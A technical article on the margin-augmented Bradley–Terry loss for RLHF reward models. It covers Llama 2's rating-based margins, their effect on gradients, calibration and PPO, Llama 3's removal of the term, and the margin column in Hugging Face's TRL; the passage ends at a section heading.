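# The Margin-Augmented Bradley–Terry Loss for Training Reward Models

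## The standard reward-model loss and the margin Llama 2 added

The margin-augmented Bradley–Terry loss is a formula for training reward models, which score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It extends the standard formula with a margin, a number that depends on how strongly a person preferred one response to another. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Llama 2*, when Meta released the language models of that name.

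### Reward models and preference pairs

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though it is hard to write down what makes an answer good. RLHF uses these preferences to train language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) splits the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally they generate responses with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

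A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that rates the response's quality. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with one that outputs a single score. The reward model stands in for a human judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and argued that getting every reward directly from a person would be prohibitively expensive because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

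Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better one, and the two are labeled "chosen" and "rejected" accordingly. Annotators could instead grade each response on a scale, but Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning their preferences.

### From a reward gap to a probability

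Preference pairs contain choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. A reward model can output any number, including a negative one, so the strength of a response is set to e^r, where r is its score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the chosen response's strength then leaves

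P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

Δ is the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a person prefers the chosen response. A gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%, and a gap of −1, where the model scores the rejected response higher, means 27%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. One unit of reward gap equals about 174 Elo points.

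A probability suits the data better than a hard rule would, because annotators disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The probabilities implied by the reward gaps are well calibrated if they match how often people actually prefer the higher-scoring response. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic checked this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness data, and slightly under-confident when trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

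The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A single score therefore means nothing without a chosen zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set one after training by shifting all scores so that the reference summaries in its dataset averaged 0. Doubling every score, however, does change the probabilities, turning a 73% preference into an 88% one. The scale of the scores therefore matters for the margin, which is in the same units.

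### The plain loss

A loss function measures how badly a model's output fits a training example, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. The plain Bradley–Terry loss follows from maximum likelihood, which selects the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

Suppose the model gives two pairs the gaps 1 and 3. It then assigns the annotators' choices the probabilities 0.731 and 0.953, and if the choices are independent, the probability of both together is the product, 0.696. With a million pairs such a product would be too small to work with, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A minus sign then turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair contributes

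plain loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

with natural logarithms throughout. In the example the two pairs contribute 0.313 and 0.049, which add up to 0.362, the negative logarithm of 0.696. A tie in the scores costs 0.693, and a gap of −1 costs 1.313. The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never quite reaches zero.

Christiano and colleagues used a slightly more complex version in 2017. They let annotators declare a tie, which the loss counted as half a vote for each side, and they assumed a 10% chance that an annotator had answered at random, because people still make some errors even when one option is far better. Later language-model work adopted the simpler form above, first for summaries of Reddit posts and then for general instructions in InstructGPT. Touvron and colleagues start from this simpler form.

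### What the plain loss leaves out

The loss −log σ(Δ) does not depend on how much better the annotator found the chosen response. Suppose the model gives two pairs the same gap of 1, but the annotator called the chosen response "significantly better" in one pair and "slightly better" in the other. Both pairs have a loss of 0.313 and the same gradient with respect to the gap. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) lists this as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry loss and argues that a reward model should also capture the distance between two responses.

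Developers have often had the missing information. Bai and colleagues' interface let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the team used these ratings only to discard comparisons with the weakest preference, then treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. In the InstructGPT work, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and the loss treats the pair of first and ninth the same way as the pair of first and second. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) explains that rankings are reduced to chosen and rejected responses because this makes training data that are easy to optimize.

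Choices alone still carry some information about the strength of a preference, because the reward gap that minimizes the total loss grows with agreement. If 100 people judge one pair and 60 of them choose the same response, the best gap is log(60/40), or about 0.41. If 95 of them agree, it is log(95/5), or about 2.94. When each pair has only one judgment, the model can learn this only by generalizing across many similar pairs. Touvron and colleagues report that their annotators did agree more often on pairs whose responses were further apart. A strength rating provides the same kind of evidence directly for each pair. How much it adds presumably depends on how much the model has already learned from the choices alone.

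### Llama 2's preference data

Meta's annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Anthropic's open helpfulness dataset, which Meta also used, has 122,387. For each comparison, the annotator wrote a prompt and saw two responses, which came from different variants of the model to make them more varied. The annotator had to pick one and say how much better it was: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better / unsure".

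Meta collected judgments of helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines, because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might help the person who asked for them but would be unsafe. For the same reason, Touvron and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each quality, so that neither model had to learn both.

As each new version of the chat model wrote better responses, annotators found it harder to choose between two good ones. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply over the batches, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. A method that relies on strong preferences therefore had proportionally fewer to use in the later batches, which were also the largest.

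### The margin loss

The motive that Touvron and colleagues state is simple. They had a four-level rating for every one of their own pairs, and they wanted to use it to teach the model to give "more discrepant scores" to responses that differed more. So they subtracted a margin m from the reward gap inside the loss:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

The Llama 2 paper writes the margin as m(r), where r is the annotator's rating, not a reward. The margin depends only on this rating. The developers set one number for each rating before training starts, and it stays fixed during training.

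Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. The plain loss is −log σ(1) = −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the annotator rated the chosen response "significantly better" and that rating carries a margin of 3, the loss becomes −log σ(1 − 3) = −log 0.119 = 2.127, almost seven times as much. The model ranks the two responses correctly in both cases, but with the margin, the gap has to grow from 1 to 4 to bring the loss back down to 0.313. On the Elo scale used in chess, a margin of 3 is equivalent to a handicap of about 520 points for the chosen response.

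Touvron and colleagues published two sets of margins, one small and one large. The table gives both, with the loss each produces for the same pair at Δ = 1.

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Loss at Δ = 1 | Large margin | Loss at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.693 | 3 | 2.127 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.540 | 2 | 1.313 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.414 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.313 |

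In the bottom row, the margin is 0, so the margin loss equals the plain loss. Wherever the score gap equals the margin, the margin loss is 0.693, the same as the plain loss when the two scores are tied. With the large set, a model therefore gets a loss of 0.693 even when it scores a "significantly better" response 3 points higher, which means a 95% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry reading.

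The large margins are three times the small ones, and within each set the steps are equal. Equal steps imply that the distance from "slightly better" to "better" is the same as the distance from "better" to "significantly better", but annotators may not use the words that way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects more broadly that the margin function is specified by hand rather than derived from a model of how people assign ratings. The arithmetic supports this objection. Under the plain model, the probability that a person prefers the first response and the probability that they prefer the second add up to 1. With a margin of 3 in both, at a gap of 1, the two values become 0.119 and 0.018, which add up to 0.137, so σ(Δ − m) is no longer the probability that a person prefers the chosen response.

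The margin has to be justified by results, and in Meta's own test both sets of margins slightly raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy. Lambert reports that Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after its benefit diminished with scale, which would fit the idea that enough plain choices provide most of the information that ratings do. Anyone reproducing the Llama 2 recipe also has to fill in two details that Touvron and colleagues omit when presenting the loss and the test: which set of margins the final reward models used, and what margin was given to pairs from open datasets, whose annotators never used Meta's four-level scale.

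## What the margin does to training and to reward scores

Training changes a reward model's weights according to the slope of the loss. A margin changes that slope, and therefore the score gaps the model learns.

### The push on the reward gap

An equivalent form of the margin loss is log(1 + e^(m − Δ)). Its slope with respect to the reward gap is −σ(m − Δ). Training moves against the slope, so every pair pushes its own gap wider with a strength of

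push = σ(m − Δ).

Without a margin, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap Δ has magnitude σ(−Δ), which is the probability the model gives to the response the annotator rejected. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 95%, the magnitude is only 0.05. A margin of m changes the magnitude to σ(m − Δ), as if the gap were m points smaller.

| Reward gap Δ | Push with m = 0 | Push with m = 1 | Push with m = 3 |
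|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |

A margin has little effect on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. At a gap of −3, the plain push is already close to its maximum of 1, and a margin of 3 adds only 0.045. The effect is much larger on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 3, the same margin raises the push from 0.047 to 0.5. So the margin mostly lets the model keep learning from pairs that would have little effect on training under the plain loss.

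When the gap equals the margin, the push is still 0.5, the same as the plain loss gives on a tie. Beyond the margin it fades gradually, to about 0.05 once the gap is 3 points past it. The margin loss is a smoothed version of the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), whose push stops at the margin. A squared error, (Δ − m)², would instead make the margin a target, because the push would vanish at Δ = m and reverse beyond it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the margin loss as assuming that the gap must be at least as large as the margin. That captures the intent, but the formula contains no such threshold.

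How far the weights move also depends on the two responses. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) split the size of an update into the push and the sensitivity of the gap to the weights. This sensitivity grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, while a correct program and a copy with one logical error are close together. If both pairs have the same gap, the programs produce the smaller update, even though the choice between them may be just as clear.

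A margin can correct this only in part, because it changes only the push. On a tied pair, it can raise the push from 0.5 to just under 1 at most. If the two programs are a third as far apart as the refusal and the harmful answer, the programs still move the final scoring layer less, even with a very large margin on them and none on the other pair. Xie and colleagues found no consistent gain from the margin in their experiments, and suspect noisy margin values also contributed.

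### The best gap when annotators disagree

If everyone prefers the same response, widening the gap between the two responses' scores always lowers the loss, so there is no best gap. A finite best gap exists only if some people choose the other response. In practice, training ends before the gap can grow without limit. Touvron and colleagues went through their data only once because longer training led to overfitting.

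Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A and the rest prefer B. Let Δ be A's score minus B's, and let every judgment carry the same margin m. The judgments for A push the gap up with a total strength of p·σ(m − Δ), and the judgments for B push it down with (1 − p)·σ(m + Δ). The average loss is lowest where the two balance:

p·σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p)·σ(m + Δ).

With m = 0, the solution is log(p/(1 − p)), which is the best gap under the plain loss. The table also gives the solutions for two other margins. The numbers in brackets are the probabilities that the gaps imply under the Bradley–Terry model. These are idealised calculations, not experimental results. They assume that training can set each pair's gap separately, whereas in a real model all pairs share the same weights.

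| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 80% | 1.39 (80%) | 2.15 (90%) | 4.10 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

The majority's choice still scores higher in every cell, so a test that checks only the order of the two scores would show no difference. But the margin makes the implied probabilities more extreme. A 60/40 split looks like 68/32 with a margin of 1 and like 91/9 with a margin of 3. The 91/9 case should be rare, because people who disagree about which response is better will seldom both call the difference significant. A 60% majority with a margin of 1 and a 90% majority with a margin of 3 are more plausible, and both give score gaps that are too wide.

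A conversion formula could correct the probabilities if every pair had the same margin, but margins differ and a new pair comes without one. A gap of 2.20 corresponds to a 90% majority if the margin was 0, 81% if it was 1, and 59% if it was 3, so the gap alone is not enough to recover the probability.

Researchers usually measure this mismatch by the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) applies to predicted preference probabilities. To calculate it, they sort predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with how often people preferred that response, and average the differences. If every pair were a 60/40 split, the error would be about 8 percentage points with a margin of 1 and 31 with a margin of 3.

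Unequal margins can even give the less popular response the higher score. If 60% of annotators choose A but call the difference negligible (a margin of 0), while 40% choose B and call it significantly better (a margin of 3), the pushes balance with B about 0.48 ahead. The plain loss would put A ahead by 0.41. Because no push can exceed 1, a minority of less than a third cannot outweigh a majority whose margin is 0. The minority needs to be just over 34% with Llama 2's large margins and about 41% with its small ones.

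Whether this is a flaw depends on what the ratings mean. If "significantly better" means the same to everyone, there is a case for giving more weight to the people who care more. But if some annotators simply use strong words more readily, the loss gives their preferences extra weight because of their word choice. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgments for most of their pairs, on a scale that recorded both direction and strength. Agreement was 0.489, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, on a measure that penalises large disagreements most heavily. It rose to 0.878 only after they kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, and removed pairs with no overall preference. A single unfiltered rating is therefore a rather noisy basis for a margin.

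### Meta's test on the helpfulness model

Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model with no margin, the small margins, and the large ones, and measured how often each version scored the chosen response higher. The table gives the percentages.

| Annotator's rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
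| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The largest improvement is 1.6 points, on "significantly better" pairs with the large margin, and the average rose by half a point or less. The results have no error bars. The test set held 1,000 examples from each weekly batch, so the 14 batches supplied at most about 14,000 helpfulness pairs. At that size, each average has a sampling standard error of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the improvement in the average. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all three versions were tested on the same pairs. Still, repeating the experiment with different random seeds could easily reverse the order of the two margins, whose averages differ by 0.1 points.

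The large margin did better than the small one on every rating except "negligibly better / unsure", where it scored 0.7 points lower and fell slightly below the version without a margin. The push formula suggests a reason. At a score gap of 1, the plain loss gives "significantly better" and "negligibly better" pairs the same push, 0.269. The small margins raise the push on the "significantly better" pair to 0.5 and the large ones raise it to 0.881, while the push on the other pair stays at 0.269. Near-ties then have less relative influence on the weights, so the model may learn less about the details that separate them. This explanation is an inference, and the 0.7-point difference could also be noise.

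Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. That favors the large margin, but near-ties made up a growing share of the pairs in later rounds. The final helpfulness model's accuracy on the two strongest ratings, 80.7 and 67.5, is identical to that of the large-margin version, which may mean Meta settled on the large margin. But its accuracy on the two weaker ratings, 60.9 and 54.7, matches neither version, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

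Accuracy is also an indirect test of a margin meant to spread the scores, because it counts only which score is higher.

### Scores at the extremes

Touvron and colleagues also plotted histograms of the test-set scores. The margin pushed scores towards the extremes in what they call a "binary split pattern", and the larger margin had a stronger effect.

The calculation for divided annotators could explain part of this. Llama 2's reward models pass the raw score through the logistic function, which puts the result between 0 and 1. Suppose 90% of people would prefer the same response in a pair, and the two raw scores are equally far above and below zero. Without a margin, the best gap between the raw scores is 2.20, which gives final scores of 0.25 and 0.75. With a margin of 3, the best gap is 5.08, and the final scores are 0.07 and 0.93. Larger margins therefore widen the gap and move the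 final scores closer to 0 and 1, as in the histograms.

The calculation does not fully explain the two separate peaks. It concerns score gaps between responses to the same prompt, while a histogram mixes responses to many prompts, so wider gaps could equally have produced one broad hump of raw scores. The two responses in a near-tie, where the margin is 0, should also have kept similar scores, although the loss does not prevent both from ending up at the same extreme.

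Lambert discusses the margin loss under regularization, meaning methods that keep a model from fitting its training signal too closely. However, the margin increases the size of the scores, which regularization usually reduces.

### Why PPO is sensitive to the change

Touvron and colleagues concluded from the histograms that reward calibration deserved more work, because reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. Elsewhere they call their reward models well calibrated, by which they mean that responses people rated higher on a seven-point scale also received higher average scores. A model can be well calibrated in that sense and still exaggerate the difference between two responses.

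Whether the exaggeration matters depends on how developers use the scores. Until the fourth version of its RLHF-trained chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the language model writes several responses to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. This method uses only the order of the scores, so stretching them doesn't change which response is chosen. Later versions added PPO, which raises or lowers a response's probability by an amount that depends on how far its score is above or below the expected score.

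PPO training usually subtracts a penalty from the reward to keep the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed. Lambert derives that the best possible model under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A reward gap of Δ between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(Δ/β). For the same 90/10 split in people's preferences, the gap is 2.20 without a margin and 5.08 with a margin of 3. With β = 1, chosen here to keep the numbers small, the first gap multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by 9, and the second multiplies them by 161.

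Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer could compensate for a uniform stretch by increasing the penalty. Meta used a more automatic method, reversing the logistic function to recover the raw scores and then "whitening" them, which means shifting and rescaling them to a standard average and spread. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for keeping training stable and balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

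Whitening cancels a uniform stretch of the scores, but it cannot turn two clusters back into an even spread. Suppose four responses have raw scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. After whitening, the best two are 0.89 apart. If the raw scores are −3, −2, 2 and 3 instead, the best two are still 1 point apart before whitening but only 0.39 apart afterwards, because the distance between the clusters dominates the spread. The language model would learn mainly to avoid the lower cluster and would get a weaker signal about which of two good responses is better. That could be a problem late in training, when most responses are good.

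*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software engineering agents, makes a related argument about calibration. It treats the score as the probability that an agent's attempt at a task is good. If attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed only 70% of the time, their reward is too high by 0.2 on average, and this error enters every update of the agent. *SWE-RM* also links larger calibration errors to noisier updates and less stable training. The argument applies only loosely to Llama 2, because Meta whitened the raw scores and did not use them as probabilities of success. The ablation tested only the reward model and did not compare chat models trained with and without the margin, so it does not show whether the split pattern did any harm.

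### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta removed the margin from the loss for its next generation of models but kept the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains the removal only by saying that the margin's benefit shrank as the data grew. It gives no figures, so the size of the remaining benefit is unknown.

Other changes in the recipe may have contributed, though Meta does not say so. Annotators still rated their preferences on four levels, but Meta trained the reward model only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded those with similar responses. A margin would therefore have had less variation to encode. Under Llama 2's large margins, the push at a gap of 1 ranged from 0.269 for the weakest rating to 0.881 for the strongest. For the two ratings that remained, it would have ranged only from 0.731 to 0.881. The filter also already used the ratings, in effect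 giving the weaker pairs a weight of zero.

The filter could also have increased the margin's benefit, because it removed the near-ties, the only pairs on which the large margin had done worse than no margin, and kept the pairs on which it had helped most. Less variation in preference strength is therefore a plausible reason for the smaller benefit, but it is unlikely to be the only one.

Wide reward gaps were also less useful for Llama 3. Meta tried PPO but preferred direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a reward model's scores. Meta still used the reward model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 responses for further training, and to help select high-quality examples by marking those in the top quarter of scores. Both uses depend on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps, so a margin could help only by improving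 the ranking.

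## Where margin values come from, and the option in TRL

The margin loss needs a number for every preference pair. Meta had its annotators' ratings, but many preference datasets record only which response won. Developers with such data can compute margins from the responses' quality scores, if they have them, or estimate margins another way. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, has supported margins since at least 2024.

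### The margin column

TRL's `RewardTrainer` trains a reward model on a table with one preference pair per row. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation page for this trainer, told users of version 0.8.6 to add a column named `margin`. Its example was

margin = score_chosen − score_rejected.

The two scores are ratings already in the dataset, for instance from a language model acting as a judge. They are not outputs of the reward model being trained.

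Hugging Face's general training code can delete any column that the model does not take as input, including the margin column, since a reward model takes only text. The 2024 source code from Hugging Face turns this deletion off when the user relies on the default data collator, the component that assembles rows into a batch. In a 2025 version of the collator, Hugging Face checks whether the first row of a batch has a margin and, if it does, collects the margins of all the rows. The loss function then scores both responses in each pair and subtracts the rejected score from the chosen one. If the batch has margins, it subtracts those too; otherwise it computes the plain loss. Zare Chavoshi, in *Source code for easydel.trainers.reward_trainer._fn*, handles the two cases the same way for EasyDeL, a training library built on JAX.

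The collator checks only the first row for a margin, so every row needs one. A developer who merges a rated dataset with an unrated one therefore has to fill in the missing margins. Setting them to 0 gives the unrated pairs the plain loss, but it also treats them as if an annotator had rated the difference negligible. Setting them to the average margin treats them as typical pairs, which may be more accurate.

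The 2024 trainer uses the same loss function for evaluation, so margins in the test data raise the evaluation loss too, even if the model's scores stay the same. To compare a margin run with a plain one, a developer should use accuracy or remove the margin column from the test data.

### A likely bug in the older code

The two pieces of older code seem incompatible. The loss function receives the scores as a column, with one row per pair, while the collator delivers ordinary margins as a flat list. When PyTorch, the software underneath TRL, subtracts a flat list from a column, it subtracts every margin from every reward gap instead of matching them row by row, which produces a square table. A batch of eight pairs, TRL's default per device, yields 64 values, and the loss is their average.

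Each pair then gets the push averaged over all the margins in its batch. Suppose a batch holds two pairs, a "significantly better" pair with a margin of 3 and a near-tie with a margin of 0, and the two responses in each pair have equal scores. The correct pushes are 0.953 and 0.5, but the square table gives both pairs 0.726, which is too little for the first pair and too much for the second.

This conclusion comes from reading the code and PyTorch's rules, not from a training run, and the two files date from different years. If it is right, experiments with these versions may have used something closer to a uniform margin than to Llama 2's method. Storing each margin as a one-element list would avoid the problem, because the margins would then also form a column. A batch size of 1 would avoid it too.

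### What TRL documents now

Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* still had the margin instructions in April 2025, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* had them that September. By August 2026, *Reward Modeling* covered only the plain loss and an optional term that keeps scores centered around zero. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists research papers and the TRL settings that go with them, still includes the instruction to add a `margin` column. Its example converts Llama 2's four ratings into the small set of margins, from 0 to 1, instead of subtracting scores, as before.

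Reward modeling is also among the stable trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, so the option probably still exists. But documentation can lag behind code, and two related parts of the code have changed. The trainer now deletes unused columns by default. It also has a new default collator, and the version printed in Hugging Face's *Data collators* is too abbreviated to show whether margins pass through. If either part dropped the margin column, training could continue with the plain loss and no error message.

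A developer can check this with one batch of two pairs, provided the model gives them different reward gaps. The table shows the loss for gaps of 0 and 2. By default, TRL turns off dropout, a source of randomness during training, so the same batch should give the same loss as long as the weights do not change.

| Margins of the two pairs | Correct loss | Column ignored | Margins mixed between pairs |
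|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.588 | 0.410 | 1.295 |
| 0 and 3 | 1.003 | 0.410 | 1.295 |

The `margin` column is easy to confuse with a metric of the same name that TRL now logs. Hugging Face defines the metric as the average difference between the chosen and rejected rewards. That is the reward gap Δ, an output of the model, whereas the column holds m, an input to the loss. TRL logs the metric even if the dataset has no margin column, so its presence does not show that the option is active. A run with an average m of 3 could correctly log a `margin` of 1.2.

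TRL has another margin in SimPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Hugging Face calls it a "target reward margin" and recommends setting it to 1.375. The margin is the same for every pair, so it doesn't reflect preference strength.

### Choosing the scale

Subtracting two scores gives a margin in the units of the rating scale, which may not suit the loss. If a judge gives the chosen response 9 out of 10 and the rejected one 3, the margin is 6, twice the largest value in Llama 2. When the reward model scores the two responses equally, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference then has a magnitude of 0.998. On a 100-point scale, the same judgment would give a margin of 60.

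The push cannot exceed 1, so such margins do not make the gradient explode, but they barely distinguish between pairs early in training. At a tie, raising the margin from 0 to 1 increases the push by 0.231, while raising it from 6 to 7 increases it by less than 0.002. A difference of 6 points therefore has almost the same effect as one of 7 until the reward gaps grow to a similar size. Such margins also drive the scores far apart. If 90% of annotators prefer one response and every judgment has a margin of 6, the best reward gap is about 8.1, compared with 2.2 under the plain loss.

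A simple remedy is to choose the largest margin first and scale everything else to fit:

m = M · d / D.

Here d is the difference between the two ratings, D is the largest difference the scale allows, and M is the largest margin the developer wants. On a scale from 1 to 10, D is 9. The table shows the push at tied reward scores for raw differences and for two choices of M, which match the maximums of Llama 2's large and small sets.

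| Ratings | Raw difference | Push, raw | Push, M = 3 | Push, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.528 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.661 |
| 10 and 1 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.731 |

Dividing by the largest possible difference works poorly if most ratings are close together. When nearly all pairs differ by only 1 or 2 points, their margins are close to zero and the loss is close to the plain Bradley–Terry loss. A developer could instead divide by a high percentile of the differences and cap the few that exceed it, or sort the differences into four groups and use Llama 2's values. The choice of M matters less than the margins that typical pairs receive, and testing two or three values in a small experiment is safer than copying Meta's numbers.

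Rescaling does not remove noise. If each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two ratings has an error of about 1.4 points. The margin between ratings of 9 and 8 is then mostly noise, while the margin between ratings of 9 and 3 is fairly reliable.

TRL's option for centering rewards does not solve the problem of scale either. It penalizes the squared sum of the two scores, so scores of 5 and −5 incur no penalty even though they are 10 points apart.

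With a margin of 0, the loss is the plain loss, which still pushes tied scores apart, so it does not train the model to treat two responses as equally good. Ties need either a different loss or removal from the data. Hugging Face filters them out in an example that converts human votes into preference pairs.

Margins can be negative when the choice and the scores come from different judges. Suppose a person chose a response that an automated judge rated 3 over one that it rated 9. The margin is −6, and the push when the reward model scores both responses equally falls to about 0.002. The loss still favors the person's choice, but the pair has almost no effect on training. That may be reasonable if the automated judge is more reliable than the person, and harmful if the judge has a bias that the human data were meant to correct. Setting negative margins to 0 restores the ordinary push for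 these pairs. A developer should count them before training, since a large number suggests that the two judges use different criteria or that someone subtracted the columns in the wrong order.

### Estimating margins without ratings

If a dataset has no ratings, the margin can come from a reward model's confidence, an idea that dates from at least 2024. In the simplest version, a developer trains a first reward model with the plain loss, treats its reward gap on each pair as an estimate of preference strength, and uses a fraction of that gap as the margin for a second model.

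The first model has learned from many similar pairs, so its gap can reflect how consistently people prefer one kind of response. But the second model could learn this directly from the same choices. The margins also carry over the first model's errors. Suppose the first model wrongly scores the chosen response 2 points lower, and the developer halves the gap to get a margin of −1. If the second model makes the same mistake, the push to correct it is 0.731, instead of 0.881 without the margin. The method therefore weakens the correction where the first model was wrong. It also weakens the influence of labels that annotators got wrong, and distinguishing the two cases requires fresh human judgments. Estimating each margin with a model that did not train on that pair would at least prevent the first model from becoming confident through memorization.

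A variant recalculates the margin from the current model throughout training. Let the margin be cΔ, where c is a fixed fraction and each update treats the margin as a constant. The push is then σ(−(1 − c)Δ). If a share p of annotators prefers one response, the pushes balance at

Δ = log(p/(1 − p)) / (1 − c).

With c = 1/2, every best gap is twice as large as under the plain loss. For an 80% majority, the best gap is 2.77 instead of 1.39, and a gap of 2.77 implies a probability of 94%. As c approaches 1, the best gap grows without limit. In this idealised case, the margin adds no information about preference strength and only stretches the scores. Any benefit in practice would have to come from how the margin affects learning during training.

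*Act-Adaptive Margin* sets each pair's margin using the model's internal knowledge, so it also avoids extra human labels. This could add information missing from the preference data, because a pretrained language model has learned from far more text. For example, the margin may reflect that one reply fits a fictional character much better than another. However, language models also have biases, such as toward familiar phrasing, and a margin that reflects these biases would strengthen them whenever they agreed with the annotator's choice. Comparing the estimates with human strength ratings on pairs the model has not seen would show how reliable they are.

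Other researchers have computed margins with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Here the two distributions are the chosen and the rejected responses. Each possible match between a chosen and a rejected response is given a number that takes into account how similar the two are in meaning and how far apart the reward model currently scores them. The method then finds the matching plan with the lowest total. The resulting margins direct training toward harder pairs.

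That purpose differs from Llama 2's and is sometimes the opposite. If two programs are nearly identical but only one is correct, a larger margin makes sense, because the preference is strong and the margin partly offsets the smaller weight updates that Xie and colleagues found for similar responses. Two equally good paraphrases are also similar, but a larger margin on them makes the model learn more from a choice that is nearly random. Similarity in meaning adds information that the choices lack, while the predicted reward gap is the model's own estimate, but neither is enough to tell these two kinds of pairs apart.

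The method most likely to add new information asks human annotators to compare two preference pairs and say in which one the preference is stronger, so they no longer have to decide what "significantly better" means. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn these judgments into numerical strengths. If two pairs have strengths s₁ and s₂, the probability that an annotator calls the first preference stronger is σ(s₁ − s₂).

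Like reward scores, these strengths have no natural zero. This does not matter for reward scores, but it does for margins, because a margin of 2 affects training very differently from a margin of 0. So the developer still has to choose a scale and a zero point, for instance by giving the weakest preferences a margin of 0. Each judgment also requires reading four responses, and fully sorting 1,000 pairs could take more than 8,500 judgments. A practical system therefore has to collect a sample and use a model to predict the rest, which brings back some of the model's errors.

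Any of these methods can appear to work even if its margin estimates are poor, because any positive margin makes the model keep learning from pairs it already ranks correctly. A useful control is to shuffle the estimated margins among the pairs and train again, which preserves the distribution of margins but removes their link to preference strength. If the shuffled version does just as well, the improvement came from larger margins in general and not from the estimates.

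## Other losses that use preference strength, and how they compare

Besides subtracting a margin inside the logarithm, a developer can use a strength rating to weight the pair, to set a target for the reward gap, or to set a target for the preference probability. All of these losses correct a wrong ranking, and they differ mainly in what they do once the model ranks the pair correctly.

### After the model ranks a pair correctly

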